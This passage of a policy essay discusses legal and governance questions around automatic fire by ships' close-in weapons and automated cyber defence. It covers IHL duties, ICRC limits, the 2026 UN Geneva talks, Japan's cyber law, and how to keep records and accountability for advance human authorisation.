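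The Pentagon also wants faster legal reviews. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum that gives lawyers ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the rules on using such weapons stay the same. Ten days may be plenty for a system another service has already cleared. But a good review of a new automatic mode depends on tests of what the system mistakes for a drone, so it matters whether lawyers can insist on seeing those results before the ten days begin.

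### British and Turkish policy

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can supervise the weapon as it operates or set its limits beforehand. The ministry says supervision may be impractical in some cases, such as when a ship's defences against hypersonic missiles might have to open fire faster than a person could react. Britain rules out weapons without any such involvement, whereas the Pentagon sends unusual designs to senior officials, who may approve them. For a close-in gun, the two policies have much the same result, since both let a captain authorise automatic fire in advance. Neither policy sets a minimum time for a person to decide.

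Türkiye has resisted more detailed rules. At UN expert talks in 2026, its delegate accepted the group's report on the understanding that it created no new legal standards, no duty of constant direct human control and no commitment to a binding treaty, according to a UN transcript. Constant control would be unworkable in the last seconds of a missile attack, but states could require it for other weapons and exempt ships' close-in defences, much as the Pentagon exempts them from its senior review.

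### Authorising a class of targets

A warship may defend itself against an attack that has begun or is imminent, using no more force than it needs. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell a crew when they may fire, usually refer to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises the duties that international humanitarian law adds in an armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, a crew may attack only military targets. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including checking what the target is and calling off the attack if it turns out to be civilian.

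The law places these duties on people and states, even when a machine fires. A commander who authorises a class of engagements has to meet them through the conditions set on that authorisation, because nobody will assess each object individually. What is feasible depends on the time available, including the time before the attack. A captain who had an hour beforehand to look up airline schedules can't excuse a mistake on the grounds that there were only eight seconds in which to fire.

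Suppose a small object is flying towards a ship at 50 metres a second, 30 metres above the open sea and far from any air route, and the ship has been under drone attack all morning. Nothing with people on board is likely to fly like that so far from land, so these conditions largely satisfy the legal requirement to distinguish military targets from civilians. Proportionality is easy to satisfy as long as no fishing boat is in the line of fire. If the object turns out to be a research drone, the ship will have destroyed somebody's equipment but killed no one. A commander could reasonably authorise automatic fire at this class of object for the rest of the raid.

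Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 metres a second and a height of 3,000 metres, a few kilometres from a civil air route. It doesn't answer the ship's IFF query or its radio calls. An airliner with a faulty transponder, or one whose pilots are on the wrong radio channel, would look the same. The convention on civil aviation bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight, though it preserves their right of self-defence. Under the San Remo Manual, a non-binding statement of the law of naval warfare, crews in doubt should presume that a protected aircraft is not helping the enemy. The crew can compare the track with the schedule, ask air traffic control or warn the aircraft again. A commander should therefore exclude this class of aircraft from automatic fire and decide each case. If the aircraft launches a missile, the ship may already have permission to engage the missile,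 because it belongs to a different class.

How long an authorisation lasts also matters. If c civil aircraft pass through the area each hour, and each has a probability q of meeting the firing conditions by mistake, the expected number of wrongful engagements in t hours is

c × q × t

With invented figures of ten aircraft an hour and a q of 1 in 10,000, fifteen minutes on the automatic-fire setting carries a risk of about 1 in 4,000 of a wrongful engagement. If the crew leave the setting on for 30 days, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises to 0.72, and the chance of at least one is 51%. Over open sea, with one civil aircraft a day, the risk over 30 days is about 0.3%.

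Proportionality applies to each attack, and states have not settled whether a month of automatic fire counts as one attack or many. Either way, the commander should consider the risk over the whole month, because the order permits automatic fire for that long.

### The limits the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people cannot predict. Since 2021 it has proposed that states limit all other autonomous weapons by type of target, duration and area of use, and how much force they may use before a person has to decide again. It would also keep these weapons away from civilians where possible and require that people be able to step in.

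These limits affect different parts of the calculation above. A shorter duration reduces t. A smaller area, or one without civilians, reduces c. Restricting the targets to objects that are always military, such as missiles, reduces q. A limit on scale can prevent a second and third mistake, though not the first. In open water, a close-in gun that defends a ship against missiles already meets most of the limits, but it meets fewer in the Strait of Hormuz.

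ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) calls on governments to write such rules. One argument for making them binding is accountability, since the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The UN human rights office also warns, according to Anews, that unless states prohibit weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain them. Russia and the United States, among others, argue that existing humanitarian law is enough.

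The opponents' argument is reasonable for a ship's last layer of defence, where the targets are objects, the engagement is short, and requiring approval for every shot could get the crew killed. It is weaker for a weapon that searches a town for hours. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks but sets no maximum duration or area, so two commanders could apply it in good faith and reach very different limits. A treaty could narrow that range, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance because a software update can remove the requirement for a weapon to wait for approval.

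### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

The UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, passed the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly asked the convention's expert group to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". According to UN General Assembly records from 2023, a delegate objected that an earlier draft resolution would undermine the Geneva group, which the delegate called "the only and best forum".

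The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript, but left open whether the eventual agreement would be binding. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A close-in gun in automatic mode might well fit this description, so the final wording matters to navies.

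Many governments wanted to go further. By August more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). Brazil and six other countries then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries support binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents.

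The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a compromise. The expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that states agreed to open formal negotiations. But according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president said that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the mandate uses "develop" instead. His account is more reliable because he presided over the bargaining.

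Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) renewed its call for a treaty and regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Existing law and national policy still govern a ship's automatic fire, and the new process is due to run until 2028.

### Cyber defence at home and abroad

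Most automated cyber defence takes place in peacetime and on the defender's own machines, so humanitarian law has little bearing on it. A company that isolates its own server does not need another country's permission. It still has to comply with its contracts and with safety and privacy law. A hospital, for example, may be held responsible if software cuts off medication records and a patient is harmed as a result.

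Acting on a computer abroad is different because a state's sovereignty includes authority over the computers on its territory. Governments disagree about when remote interference violates that sovereignty. France has taken the view that penetrating French systems in a cyber attack can itself be a violation. Britain recognises no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations and asks mainly whether one state has coerced another. Britain might therefore consider it lawful for a program to delete malicious software from a foreign server without permission, while France might consider it unlawful.

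A state that breaks a rule in this way may be able to justify it as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act taken to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The response must be proportionate, stay below the use of force and be reversible as far as possible. The victim must normally give a warning first, except in an emergency. It must also be right about which state is responsible. Software can measure traffic and switch off a server within seconds, but it can rarely establish which government, if any, was behind an attack. Only states may take countermeasures, and a company that breaks into an attacker's machine may be committing a crime.

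A state can plead necessity even when the state it acts against has done nothing wrong. The danger to an essential interest must be grave and imminent, and the action must be the only way to avert it and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Suppose a hijacked server in a neutral country is about to shut down a power grid. If the grid's operator can block the server's messages, disabling the server isn't the only way to avert the danger, and the plea fails. If the intruder has already installed a program that only that server can stop, the plea is more convincing. An automated system would have to distinguish between these cases and identify what else the foreign server does.

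Japan's parliament passed an active cyber defence law in May 2025 that allows the police, and in especially serious cases the armed forces, to enter and disable computers that attackers are using, even abroad. An independent commission normally has to approve the operation first, but if there is no time, officials may act and notify the commission afterwards. Officials also consult the foreign minister when the computer is in another country. The law also lets the government analyse certain data about international communications to find attacks, and requires operators of critical infrastructure to report intrusions.

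Japan's law speeds up decisions but still leaves them to officials. Its emergency exception lets officials act without prior approval and report afterward. This is sensible when approval would take hours and an attack minutes, but a report can't undo the damage if officials disable the wrong server. Japanese law also can't settle whether an operation violated another country's sovereignty, which is a question of international law. Necessity would often be a better legal justification for Japan than countermeasures, which must target a state that has broken international law, because the country hosting a hijacked server may have done nothing wrong.

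### The "governance latency gap"

The line between home and abroad is less clear when networks depend on one another. Software that isolates part of a power grid can disrupt supply across a border without touching a foreign computer. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a paper in Canada's Balsillie Papers series, uses this case to describe a "governance latency gap". The gap arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action. For example, a compromised substation may need to be isolated within milliseconds, while approval takes minutes.

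They propose to close the gap by moving the human decision to the design stage, under four principles.

| Principle | What the operator does | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit autonomy beforehand | Write an "autonomy envelope" that lists permitted actions, untouchable equipment, time limits and a safe fallback | Whether it covers every type of action, and whether each action can be traced to a rule |
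| Escalate to a person | Hand over when an action passes set limits on time, confidence, risk or effects on others | How often the system escalates needlessly or fails to escalate |
| Allow outside audits | Keep protected logs that link each event to the data, assessment, software version and action | Whether a third party can reconstruct what happened |
| Coordinate across borders | Agree on channels, terms and notices to neighbouring operators | How quickly notices arrive, and whether both sides understand them in the same way |

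The envelope is the most useful part because an engineer can turn it into a list that software enforces. In the grid example, the software could isolate a network segment but could not change the settings of a protection relay, the device that disconnects a power line when it detects a fault.

The second principle is harder to apply. The system escalates if any one of its four limits is passed. If each limit is passed independently in 5% of incidents, nearly 19% of incidents go to a person. Yazdinejad and colleagues also want the system to escalate whenever a block has to become wider. That would be a mistake against a worm like Slammer, because the block has to widen faster than anyone can approve it. The proposed fallback of reduced authority would then let the worm keep spreading, unless operators had approved a wider block in advance.

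Yazdinejad and colleagues exclude fixed playbooks from their definition of "agentic" defence because those programs don't choose among responses. But playbooks raise much the same accountability problem, since nobody approves the individual action in either case. Their grid scenario is invented, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how often it causes harm.

A state generally answers for what its agencies do, whether or not an official intended the particular result, so the claim that sovereignty and attribution depend on identifiable human intent goes too far. If a government's own software cuts power to a neighbouring country, the lack of a human decision at that moment does not free the government of responsibility. Cases are harder when a private company runs the software, because its actions don't automatically count as the state's.

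### Who answers for an automatic act

A state can accept some responsibility without anyone being guilty of a crime. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The standard for an individual commander is usually higher, because a war crime requires intent or, on some views, recklessness. A reasonable mistake in setting the conditions under which a gun fires would not normally qualify, though it could still end the commander's career.

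Advance authorisation preserves accountability if the person who gives it understands what the machine will do, can narrow or refuse the permission, and knows of any relevant faults. The officer whose order unexpectedly launched a Patriot missile in 2003 had the authority to give it but did not understand what the system would do. Holding that officer solely responsible would have overlooked the people who designed the system's modes and the training.

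Responsibility for one wrong shot may be divided similarly. The captain is responsible for choosing the conditions and keeping them in effect. Engineers are responsible if the software did not follow those conditions, and anyone who knew that the IFF equipment was failing is responsible for not telling the captain. Investigators can tell these failures apart only if they are recorded separately.

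The records should therefore begin before the attack. For a ship, they should show who set each condition, which warnings that person had seen, when the permission was due to expire and which version of the software was running. During the engagement, the system should store the raw radar data and IFF replies, each track's label and every change to it, and the time of any hold-fire command. On a network, the log should also show what data the software had when it acted, because analysts often learn much more an hour later and may judge the action by that. An intruder with administrator access may try to erase the evidence, so a copy has to go to a machine the intruder can't reach.

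Before a commander signs the permission, testers can run the proposed conditions on recordings of ordinary civil flights. If none of 30,000 flights triggers them, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 such flights would. Recording that many flights takes 125 days at ten flights an hour. The result is valid only while the traffic and equipment stay much the same, so a new IFF fault should suspend the permission until someone has rechecked it.

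The commander needs testing too. Testers could show a captain 50 recorded tracks and ask which ones the ship would engage under the proposed settings. A captain who gets ten wrong does not understand the settings well enough to approve them, even if they are good. A security manager could do the same exercise with old network alerts.

The organisers of an exercise could test the records by secretly introducing a fault, such as a wrong speed limit or a missing IFF reply, and giving outside investigators only the logs. The investigators should be able to find the fault, the person who set the relevant condition and the last moment when someone could have stopped the shot. If they can't, a navy has little reason to expect them to manage it after a real shootdown.
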